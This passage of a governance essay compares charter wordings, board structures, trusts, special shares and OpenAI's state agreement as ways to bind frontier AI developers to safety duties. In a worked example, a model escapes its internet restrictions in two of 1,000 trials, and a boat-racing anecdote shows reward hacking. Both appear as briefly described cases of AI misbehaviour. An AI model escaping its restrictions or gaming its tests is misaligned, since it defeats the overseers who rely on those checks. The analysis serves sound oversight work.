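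Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer who cannot reward careful work can instead limit the activities that compete with that work. The employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. In an AI company, that might mean paying safety testers a fixed salary, so that they gain nothing from a launch, and banning any launch until they have finished testing.

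Delaware law does little to encourage companies to choose directors without a large stake in a launch. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, owning the company's shares does not by itself give directors a conflict of interest when they weigh profit against the public benefit. Drafters who want such directors would have to add their own rule.

### Six wordings for one decision

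Suppose a developer has built a model that can work unsupervised for days. In 1,000 trials, it twice bypassed a restriction meant to keep it off the internet. The engineers disagree about whether this matters, and two more months of tests would probably settle the question. A rival plans to launch a similar model next week. The table gives six ways to word the developer's duty, with invented text for each.

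| Wording | Sample text |
|---|---|
| General purpose clause | The company exists to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. |
| Balancing duty | Directors shall balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of people affected. |
| Strict priority | In decisions to launch a model, directors shall put public safety first and disregard profit. |
| Numerical threshold | The company shall not launch a model that escapes its restrictions in more than 1% of trials. |
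| Required procedure | A safety committee of the board shall review a written report before each launch. |
| Updated standard | The company shall meet the regulator's safety standards in force on the day of launch. |

Under the purpose clause, the directors can launch next week, because a useful model benefits people. The old *ultra vires* doctrine would not stop them either, since launching models is what the company is for. More careful wording helps only a little. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives its public benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". A board could describe either a two-month delay or a launch with extra monitoring as responsible.

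A purpose clause is still useful alongside more specific rules because courts can use it to interpret those rules. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends purpose clauses for this reason but acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on how well they work.

### Delaware's balancing duty

A safe harbour in the Delaware Code makes the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation less demanding than it looks. Directors have to consider the people whom a launch could harm, but the Code treats them as having met their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The directors in the example can launch, because they have read what both groups of engineers wrote and can give a sensible reason, such as that a careful company does more good at the frontier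 than behind it. If they chose to wait, the same provision would protect them from stockholders who wanted the revenue.

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own and expects to lose to rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. Directors who share that expectation can describe almost any launch as good for the mission.

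Goldblatt argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that the benefit corporation form suits OpenAI badly. Delaware designed it for profit-seeking companies that add a public benefit, whereas OpenAI began with a mission and adopted the form to legitimise profit. For example, the safe harbour makes sense as protection for directors who give up some profit for the public, but it equally protects those who give up some of the mission for profit.

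A court first applied the safe harbour in *Drakes Landing*, the 2026 decision that freed public benefit corporations from the duty to seek the best price. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the company needed cash and raised it from two existing investors by issuing convertible debt that would increase their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Current and former stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. The court dismissed the claims and read the "ordinary, sound judgment" condition as excluding only decisions that waste corporate assets.

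This case, which involved MPower Financing, a lender to international students, was a weak test of the public side of the duty. The plaintiffs mainly complained about their own money and did not challenge how the directors had balanced all their obligations. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the court suggested a stricter review, "PBC enhanced scrutiny", without working out what it would involve. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, emphasises that directors must balance the three interests. A board might therefore still lose in court if it never discussed the risks of a launch, but probably not if it discussed them and launched anyway.

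### Who may sue

Only stockholders can realistically enforce the balancing duty, and those who sue must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million in shares, whichever is less. In an unlisted company worth $1 trillion, the minimum would be $20 billion. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 therefore made such a suit possible for far more investors.

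The restriction has become broader. In the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), it applied to derivative suits, in which stockholders sue on the company's behalf. The current version covers any action to enforce the duty.

These rules greatly weaken Bostrom's suggestion that other governments could sue over a neglected mission, because they could sue only as stockholders. A government with a sovereign wealth fund could easily buy $2 million of listed shares. But to bring a derivative suit, it would need to have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so it could not buy shares after a dangerous launch in order to challenge it. It would also have to overcome the safe harbour, and it would probably lose unless the directors had ignored the facts, had a conflict of interest or made an absurd decision.

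A company can strengthen the duty somewhat in its certificate of incorporation. By default, a failure to balance counts as bad faith or disloyalty only if the directors had a conflict of interest, but the certificate can change this. The change would matter because Delaware companies can shield directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. The safe harbour would still cover most decisions.

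The certificate can also require public reports and outside certification. Otherwise the company only has to report to its stockholders every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit, against standards its own board chose. *AI Governance*, by the investment firm Variant, adds that stockholders can drop public benefit status by a simple majority. A charter meant to bind the company should require an outside body's consent before stockholders can weaken the safety duty.

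### Putting safety first

A strict priority for safety stops directors from weighing profit against safety. OpenAI's certificate has contained a clause of this type since its 2025 restructuring. In the example, the directors could no longer justify next week's launch by the revenue that waiting would lose. They could still argue that launching is safer because the rival is more careless and would otherwise set the industry's habits, and outsiders would find that claim hard to disprove.

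It would help if the charter put the burden of proof on the company by forbidding a launch while a serious question about a specified danger remained open. Disagreement among the engineers would then delay the launch, whereas under a balancing duty it helps the directors defend their decision, because they can cite experts on either side.

But strict priority is not always best. In the first illustration, a developer that ignored savings would do no cost-cutting, and the net gain would be 0, no better than with the owner who bears none of the harm. In the version with harm of 6√e, no cost-cutting is the best choice. So the priority suits decisions where a mistake could do much more harm than a delay, such as releasing a model or connecting it to the internet. If it applied to everything the company did, it would arguably forbid every launch, since no model is free of risk. Courts would probably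 respond by requiring only reasonable safety, which would bring back much of the balancing.

### Thresholds, procedures and changing standards

A numerical threshold is easier to check than a judgement about safety, but a developer can easily meet it without making the model safe. Two escapes in 1,000 trials is 0.2%, below the sample limit of 1%, so the developer can launch without finding out why they happened. The developer could also train the model to do well on that particular test. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses a 2016 OpenAI experiment as an analogy. Researchers rewarded an AI for scoring points in a boat-racing game, assuming that it would try to finish the race. The AI instead drove in circles to keep collecting points.

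Numerical limits also go out of date. In 1991, US export rules defined a supercomputer as a machine that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the limit six times, reaching 85 billion in 2000. By then, buyers could get around any limit by linking cheaper machines together.

Limits on the computing power used to train AI will probably become outdated in the same way. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. The limit of 10^27 calculations in MacAskill's draft treaty would therefore cover fewer and fewer of the dangerous models unless the members kept lowering it. Still, a simple numerical limit can be useful despite its errors. A 55-mile-an-hour speed limit is easier to follow and enforce than an order to drive safely, even though driving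 at 50 is sometimes dangerous.

Requiring a procedure avoids the need to define safety. Fan and Nguyen propose an amendment to corporate law that would require AI start-ups to have a safety committee of the board. A court can easily check whether the committee met and received a report. But the committee in the example could meet the evening before the launch, read about the two escapes and approve the model anyway. In Delaware, the committee's paperwork would even help the directors, as evidence that their decision was informed. The Institute for Law & AI's paper describes a similar problem in government, where agencies often treat mandatory reviews of old rules as a box-checking exercise. A committee would be more useful if its members had no stake in the launch and could block it.

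The last wording requires the developer to meet standards that a regulator keeps up to date. The drafters then don't have to predict future hazards, but the regulator has to notice them in time. After the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the chipmaker Nvidia modified two of its chips to comply and continued selling there. The department announced a rule against the modified chips a year later and put it into force within a week. That was quick for a regulator, because US agencies normally have to invite public comments on a new rule and then wait 30 days after publishing it. But a developer that updates its models almost weekly could make dozens of changes in a year. In the example, the standard in force next week might not mention escapes to the internet, so the company could launch and still comply.

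Because these wordings have different weaknesses, combining them would probably work better than using any one alone. The charter could give safety strict priority in a short list of decisions and put the burden of proof on the company. Current standards would set the minimum, and a score over the threshold would stop a launch, but a score under it would not count as permission. Under such a charter, the 0.2% result would not be enough to decide whether to launch, so the developer would have to run the two months of tests while its rival launched.

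## Who controls the board: government directors, trustees and special shares

Even a well-drafted charter leaves the directors to decide whether a question about a model is serious enough to delay its launch. The directors also hire the chief executive and rely on the chief executive's staff for evidence. A government can try to influence the board by appointing some of its members. A company can let independent trustees elect directors. The state can also hold a special share, which carries a veto or the right to appoint directors regardless of the share's economic value.

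| Who acts for the public | Who chooses them | What they can see | What they can block | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government directors of the Second Bank | The president, with the Senate's consent | Board business, but not the work of committees that leave them out | Nothing alone, with 5 votes of 25 | The president |
| Presidential directors of Fannie Mae, until 2008 | The president | The same papers as other directors | Nothing alone, with 5 votes of 18 | The president, for good cause |
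| Anthropic's trustees | The existing trustees | Advance notice of certain actions | Little directly, but they elect four of seven directors | The other trustees, when a one-year term ends |
| The US government, as holder of a share in US Steel | No one, since the president uses the share directly | Company notices and whatever its one director learns | Plant closures, a move of headquarters, cuts to promised investment | No one, unless the parties cancel the share |

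### Government directors at the Second Bank

The Second Bank of the United States was a privately managed bank that also held the federal government's money. The government owned a fifth of its stock. Under the 1816 charter, the president appointed five of the 25 directors each year, and only the president could remove them. Legally they were equal to the 20 directors whom the private shareholders elected. But Nicholas Biddle, who ran the bank, had great influence over its committees, which did most of the work.

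In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the bank. The next year he asked the government directors to find out what its managers were doing, and their reports described a board that decided very little. Jackson repeated the main findings in a paper he read to his cabinet on September 18, 1833. The charter required at least seven directors to be present for business, yet a committee of five could grant loans of any size without reporting to the board. At the start of 1833, no government director sat on a committee. The bank later gave some of them committee seats, but kept them off the committee that made the largest loans.

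The government directors also questioned the bank's spending. The board had authorised Biddle to publish material in the bank's defence, and the bank spent about $80,000 on printing and stationery in 1831 and 1832. The government directors proposed a resolution demanding a detailed account, but the majority voted it down, declared its confidence in Biddle and asked him to carry on.

Biddle's side had a reasonable complaint too. Jackson wanted to close the bank, and directors who passed its business to him looked more like informers than colleagues. In 1834 the Senate refused to confirm four of them for another term. The arrangement had worked better when relations were friendlier, and Biddle himself joined the board in 1819 as a government director. The events of 1833 therefore mainly show how government seats perform once the state and the company are already in conflict, which is the case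 that matters for a safety duty.

The reports had an effect only because Jackson had another power. He cited them when he decided to stop placing federal deposits in the bank. An AI charter with government directors should probably guarantee them a seat on whichever committee approves launches and state plainly that they may report to the government. Otherwise the majority can exclude them from the committee and accuse them of disloyalty if they complain.

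### Presidential directors at Fannie Mae

Fannie Mae's charter gave the president five of 18 board seats. At least one appointee had to come from home building, one from mortgage lending and one from real estate. All three industries benefit when Fannie Mae buys more mortgages, so these appointees had little reason to slow its growth. All five served one-year terms, had no separate veto or staff, and owed the company the same duties as the shareholder-elected directors.

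It is hard to point to a decision that Fannie Mae's five presidential directors changed. In 2004 the company's regulator, rather than its board, exposed serious accounting errors. The Bush administration stopped filling the five seats that year, and Congress abolished them in 2008. The presidential directors were always a minority, as were the three on COMSAT's board of 15. Minority directors can watch, argue and report, but they cannot stop a decision unless elected directors agree.

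### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic instead lets outsiders elect a majority of its board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits but lets the trust elect four of the seven directors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trustees choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit.

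The seven co-founders control the other three seats through a single Class F share (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything the trust does not decide, and the founders would keep that vote even if they gave away 98% of their other shares. Public shareholders can affect these votes only when most of the founders cannot agree, in which case the share follows the votes of the public's Class A stock. The share lapses once the founders' holding company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days.

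The trust's four-to-three majority depends on a "designated" seat that carries an extra condition, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. If the board's nominating committee objects to the trust's candidate for that seat, or if the trust tries to remove the designated director without cause, the committee can put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Without this seat, the trust and the founders would have three directors each. In a serious dispute between them, employees, whom technology companies usually pay partly in shares, could therefore decide who controls the board.

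Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent of management, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. But because the trust can elect most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and is exempt. The exemption allows Amodei to help decide whether to challenge the trust's choice of director.

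The trust has also left some of its power unused. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty when Anthropic filed to go public in late October. There may be a good explanation, such as a long search for the right person, but for at least five months before the filing, the trust lacked the majority it exists to hold. The board had three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous critic, notes that the chief executive broke ties under the certificate of incorporation then in force.

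### What the trustees can see and block

The Class T share entitles the trust to advance notice of certain major actions. In the certificate that loops examined, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, goes further, describing the trust as able to block important decisions. On loops's reading, the trustees would have to block decisions through their directors. This is weaker than a veto because the directors might disagree with the trustees, and replacing them would take time.

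An ordinary launch may never reach the trustees. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the filing explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. Frazier, who proposed the federal charter for AI companies, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, that he had not seen any explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model. If management can make that decision, the trustees might learn about a launch only afterwards. They could then choose different directors, but that would help only with later launches.

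### The case for the trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) notes that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Even directors who consider the public therefore answer to people who want a return. Anthropic created the trust as a stockholder with no money at stake, so that most directors would also answer to it.

Anthropic wants the trustees to intervene in extreme cases, not in daily business, where it thinks safety and commercial success usually go together. For example, they could make sure that its leaders have reason to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of trying to be first to market. In its filing, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their share also protects the company from investors who might want faster launches.

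Anthropic's trust is a sensible way to settle who may sue and vote, but it does not create a safety duty. Its legal purpose is to ensure that Anthropic carries out its balancing duty responsibly, so a trustee who approved a risky launch after honest balancing would be fulfilling that purpose.

### The critics

Mowshowitz argues that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as their share lasts, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and its membership supports this view. The first five trustees, in 2023, included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems safe. The four trustees in October 2026 were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and an astrophysicist.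 People with these backgrounds may be very good at choosing directors, but they would need help judging test results.

Other critics object to the secrecy. In early October 2026, loops complained that neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, and that the voting agreement might bind the trust to appoint particular people. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 blog post, warned that such an agreement could easily leave the trustees without practical power, even if its drafters didn't intend it. Frazier worries about the trustees themselves, and calls the selection of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

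The hardest design problem is how to remove trustees who do the job badly. Anthropic's 2023 design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the design, explains that the required supermajority would grow over time because the company would need less freedom to experiment as it gained experience and more commitment as its technology became more powerful. Lichtenberg reports that the trust's share has no expiration date, and according to Stokel-Walker, any change to the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties.

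Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call the stockholders' override a "kill switch" and see good reason for it. The only business they found before the AI companies with self-appointed guardians who could override investors was Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000 but left an independent board in charge of its social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. The next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local partner, who kept selling there. Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they judge Anthropic much less likely to have such a meltdown.

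Their argument is strong if the main danger is reckless trustees. But the public may be most at risk when trustees are right and their decision is expensive, because stockholders who could remove foolish trustees could also remove trustees whose directors had held back a profitable model for good reasons. A charter could separate the two cases by letting an independent court remove trustees for misconduct and denying stockholders any vote on removal while a safety decision was in dispute.

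### Pressure on whoever holds the seats

OpenAI's board had clear legal authority to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it on November 17, 2023. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. The episode shows that a board's legal power over the chief executive can fail within a week if employees refuse to accept its use. It does not show how a board would fare if it stopped an unsafe model, because an independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust rather than a concern about safety, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

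*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), published in November by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, compares the corporate structures of Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI capped its investors' profits before it became a public benefit corporation. All three companies say they want to benefit humanity, but Lévesque finds that they all end up following the market and settling conflicts in favour of financial interest. She attributes this to their constant need to raise money.

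The comparison covers only three companies, and because they compete with each other, it cannot show how any of them would behave without rivals. Competition could easily hide the effect of a trust that made one developer slightly more careful. But the finding is evidence against the idea that an unusual structure is enough to change a developer's behavior, since the reported outcome was the same across very different structures.

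Anthropic's accounts show how the pressure reaches directors, whoever elects them. Zinner puts the company's long-term commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Several suppliers are also shareholders. Their Class N shares carry no general vote, but their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. Zinner adds that these rights do not show that any supplier has put pressure on the company. Weiss (2026), in a law review article, argues that profit caps often fail to restrain shareholders who have strategic aims or can gain indirectly.

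The stock market listing gave Anthropic many new owners who want growth, but it also left the company with about $117 billion after fees, well above its commitments due within a year. A board that wanted two more months of tests could probably afford them. Its directors would find it harder to claim that skipping the tests was a financial necessity than would the directors of a start-up about to run out of cash.

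### Special shares

A special share lets a government block certain changes to a company's rules without running the company or holding a majority on its board. When the British government sold the radiochemicals company Amersham International in 1982, it kept one special share with a face value of £1. It did the same in many later privatisations, including British Telecom, Rolls-Royce and the airport operator BAA. Typically, the company needed the government's consent to change protected rules, such as a ban on any shareholder holding more than 15%.

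British governments rarely, if ever, used these shares to block a takeover outright. In 1988 the Treasury threatened to use its share in the oil company Britoil against a bid by BP, then let the bid succeed in return for promises about Britoil's business in Scotland. In 1989 the government gave up its share in the carmaker Jaguar early, and Ford bought the company. These shares may have deterred other buyers, but there would be no record of the bids they decided not to make. The two known cases suggest that a government with a veto will often trade it for something else.

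The European Court of Justice also limited the use of special shares. In June 2002 it ruled against France's special share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine because investors could not tell on what grounds the minister might refuse consent. On the same day it upheld Belgium's special shares in two gas companies. The Belgian minister could object to a company's decision only after it was made, within a short deadline, and to protect energy supplies. A court could review the objection. In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against Britain's special share in BAA.

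These cases concerned the free movement of capital, and they do not bind the United States. Still, the features that led the court to uphold the Belgian shares would suit an AI charter, with one exception. Stated grounds and court review make it harder for a government to use a safety veto to punish a company for its politics. The exception is the short deadline. It works for the sale of a pipeline, but a dispute over a model's behaviour might take two months of tests to settle.

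The United States adopted the device in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel and the government received one special share without paying for it. US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, shift production or jobs abroad, close certain plants early or cut the investment that Nippon promised. The government can also name a director. Within three months, US Steel reversed a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the administration would use its powers. The government used the threat to protect jobs, although it had obtained the share through a national security review.

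China combines a small stake in a company with a seat on its board. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. State investors hold similar stakes in units of other internet companies, including Weibo. No public count exists of how often their directors have vetoed anything. Formal vetoes may be unnecessary, because managers can ask the state's director in advance and know that the state can fine or close the business. The Chinese stakes give the state much better information than the British shares did, but they also help it control what users may read. Any government with a director on an AI developer's board could be tempted to control the answers the developer's models give.

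### Which powers need inside information

An outside veto works well when it covers an event that a company cannot hide and a generalist can judge. US Steel had to tell its workers about Granite City, so officials did not need their own director to find out. For an AI developer, such events include a sale of the company, a change to its charter and the construction of a data centre abroad. A small legal staff could administer a special share covering all of these. A transfer of model weights is harder to police because outsiders cannot see files being copied, so a veto over it would depend on the company giving honest notice.

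Electing directors takes somewhat more knowledge. Trustees can study a new candidate's record without access to the company, but to decide whether to reelect a director, they need to know which warnings the board received and how the director voted. Even board members may not know this if a committee does the work without them, as the Second Bank's managers showed.

A veto over launches needs the most information, because the reasons to refuse a launch are in the company's own test results. In the example of the model that escaped its restrictions twice in 1,000 trials, an outside veto holder might see only a summary reporting a score below the limit. Without its own testers, the holder would tend to approve every launch or refuse whenever something felt wrong, and such refusals would be hard to defend in court. A developer may also use a powerful model internally before launch, when there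 is no public event to veto.

A body that can stop a launch would also need a budget for its own tests and the right to question engineers without executives present. Two of Anthropic's four trustees in October 2026 were running other organisations, so they could hardly do this work themselves. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but its usefulness will depend heavily on how much information the company gives it.

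## The safety duties two states attached to OpenAI

OpenAI's safety committee is part of the closest existing test of a binding safety duty on a frontier developer. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose a restructuring that put the company on a path to the stock market. In return, OpenAI accepted duties that its competitors do not have. The agreement resembled an old charter, except that no legislature took part. The states had leverage only because OpenAI had started as a charity.

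### Why the states had a say

A nonprofit has no stockholders who can sue its directors for neglecting its purpose, so enforcing that purpose is mainly the attorney general's job. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in California, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business there.

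Charities cannot simply hand their assets to investors. In December 2024, Bonta's office reminded OpenAI that its own articles of incorporation made its assets "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose" (The Markup, 2025). In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, a coalition accused OpenAI of violating its charitable status for years and cited court decisions that require the attorney general to protect such assets. OpenAI (2025) told Bonta that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its obligations. The attorneys general then reached an agreement with the company instead of asking a court to block its plan, so it is unknown how much a court would have let them demand.

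Few AI developers are subject to this leverage. Alphabet and Meta are not charities, and Anthropic began as a company, so neither official could have asked them for a safety committee on the same grounds.

### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Under the structure OpenAI adopted in 2019, the nonprofit controlled the management of the for-profit subsidiary. Investors' profits were capped, and the nonprofit had a right to everything above the cap. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of the company's critics, adds that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. The nonprofit could therefore have kept AGI off the market if it thought that best for humanity.

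In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business alone. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that funded work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general would have lost nearly all their oversight of the business, because their power over the company comes only through the nonprofit. Jennings had opened a review that October and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. After she and Bonta pressed the company, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

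OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation received a 26% stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion, but lost its claim to profits above the cap. Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worries that this rewards the nonprofit for speed when the public might need caution. The Foundation's ordinary shares create a similar pressure, because the people who decide whether to delay a model are directors of the Foundation. At the original valuation, a 10% fall in the share price would have cost the Foundation $13 billion.

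### What OpenAI agreed to

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has 28 clauses, and Delaware obtained largely the same commitments. The table lists the clauses that matter most for safety and where a breach would be visible.

| Clause | What OpenAI agreed to | Where a breach would show |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | In safety and security matters, the company's directors consider only the mission | Board papers |
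| 9 | A committee of the nonprofit has an approval right over the company's safety and security actions | An unpublished contract and the committee's records |
| 11 | The committee may halt a release even if the model is within the risk limits | The committee's records |
| 14 | Within a year, a second director sits only on the nonprofit's board | Public lists of directors |
| 17 | The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | OpenAI's publications |
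| 19 | The nonprofit gives the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain major changes | The attorney general's files |

Anyone can check whether OpenAI is following the clauses on board seats and annual reports, but the evidence for the three clauses that deal directly with safety is in documents that OpenAI holds.

Clause 8 rules out Delaware's usual balancing in safety matters. But it gives priority to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is broader than safety. A director could argue that an early release serves the mission because the revenue will pay for the Foundation's medical research. The clause forbids directors to pursue profit for its own sake but does not clearly stop them from treating profit as a means to the mission.

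A change in the mission statement makes this argument easier to make. The statement used to include the word "safely". According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety during the restructuring. The OpenAI Foundation now gives its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

The legal effect of the missing word is uncertain. Jennings's office described the mission as including the safe development of AGI, and clause 3 preserves the mission as the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation stated it at the time. Clause 4 requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, which is a statement of principles rather than a legal charter and includes long-term safety. A court could use these facts to read safety back into the mission. Still, if directors may consider only the mission, it would have been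 wise to include safety in its wording.

In the same statement of principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Not For Private Gain points out that this promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it isn't.

The safety committee's powers are the best part of the agreement. Clause 9 covers both developing and deploying models. Under clause 11, a good test score is not permission to launch. Under clause 10, the committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend all board and board committee meetings and must receive the same safety information as the directors, access that would have helped the government directors of the Second Bank.

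### What the agreement leaves out

The memorandum does not define "safety and security". Under Clause 8, the term includes everything the committee does, which is circular because someone must first decide which matters are about safety and therefore go to the committee. A board document from September 2024 and a contract between the nonprofit and the company set out the committee's authority in more detail. OpenAI has published neither, although it had to give the contract to Bonta.

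There are also no fixed penalties. Clause 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where the state could presumably ask for an order to comply. To prove a breach of clause 8, the state would have to show that directors had considered something other than the mission, which they would be unlikely to record.

The attorneys general also gave up their main leverage at the start, much as Intelsat's members did with their orbital positions. Clause 22 made their consent depend on accurate information from OpenAI, but OpenAI does not automatically lose anything if it breaks a duty later. However, OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own, because clause 27 requires both sides to agree before the memorandum ends.

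Clause 19 requires 21 days' notice of a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction of the nonprofit's special voting rights or a move out of California. The nonprofit must pay for experts to help the attorney general review the change, and a notice that leaves out material facts does not count. The clause gives Bonta no veto, so if he objected, he would probably have to go to court within three weeks. It also does not list removal of the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety matters, although that would breach clause 8.

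The nonprofit's control also has weak points. It ends if the nonprofit gives up its special class of shares, a decision that clause 2 leaves to the nonprofit's board. The other stockholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. They held 74% of the equity at the restructuring, which would be enough if votes followed equity. The nonprofit would choose the replacements, but a director who expected to be removed might hesitate to support an expensive delay.

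### The first year

The clearest evidence that the committee uses its power is its chair Zico Kolter's testimony in a federal trial in May 2026. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), he said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

This is sworn testimony from someone who would know, and it counts in the agreement's favour. But the public does not know when the two delays happened, how long they lasted or what prompted them. The committee had its powers from September 2024, so the delays may have come before the memorandum. The company's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee, or that the delays did it little harm.

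Independence has been harder to achieve. At the restructuring, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are OpenAI customers, to both boards. On September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline in clause 14, the former Anthropic trustee Paul Christiano joined only the nonprofit's board, bringing its independent directors to two out of 11.

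The other nine can switch roles between meetings, but they cannot easily set aside what they want for the company. Clause 21 requires annual training on their two sets of duties. Clause 15 requires most company directors to be independent, but lets the company's own board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's judgement. The *OpenAI Report Card* describes a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which chief executive Sam Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held shares. OpenAI signed it about two months after the memorandum. The shareholdings don't prove that the contract was a bad one, but they show why a board with a majority of outsiders on paper may be less independent in practice.

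The committee also seems short of staff. Its members are part-time directors, and as of September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that anyone worked full-time to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires in March, mostly for grants and general operations, and still had no chief executive. When a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company "ensures safety".

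The Foundation could do something about this. Clause 13 obliges the company to lend it the people and technology it reasonably needs without charge, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. It could therefore ask for a team of testers who report to Kolter's committee. That it apparently has not done so suggests that the overlap between the boards matters more than the legal wording. (The arrangements for staff are private, so the committee may have more help than outsiders can see.)

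OpenAI's written safety policies have not kept up with the agreement either. Its Preparedness Framework sets out when a model is safe enough to release. The company had promised to review the framework every year, but by September it had not updated the text since April 2025, and the text did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document to comply with California and EU rules. California's legal penalties apply to this weaker document, which largely leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally.

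The annual report is the simplest duty to verify. OpenAI had published none by early September and appears to have published none by early December, more than a month after the restructuring's first anniversary. OpenAI could reply that clause 17 says "at least annually" but sets no date. A short deadline in the text would have removed that excuse, and a required list of contents would have helped more. Not For Private Gain wants the report to disclose each use of the committee's powers and how OpenAI interprets "safety and security".

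### The Hugging Face incident

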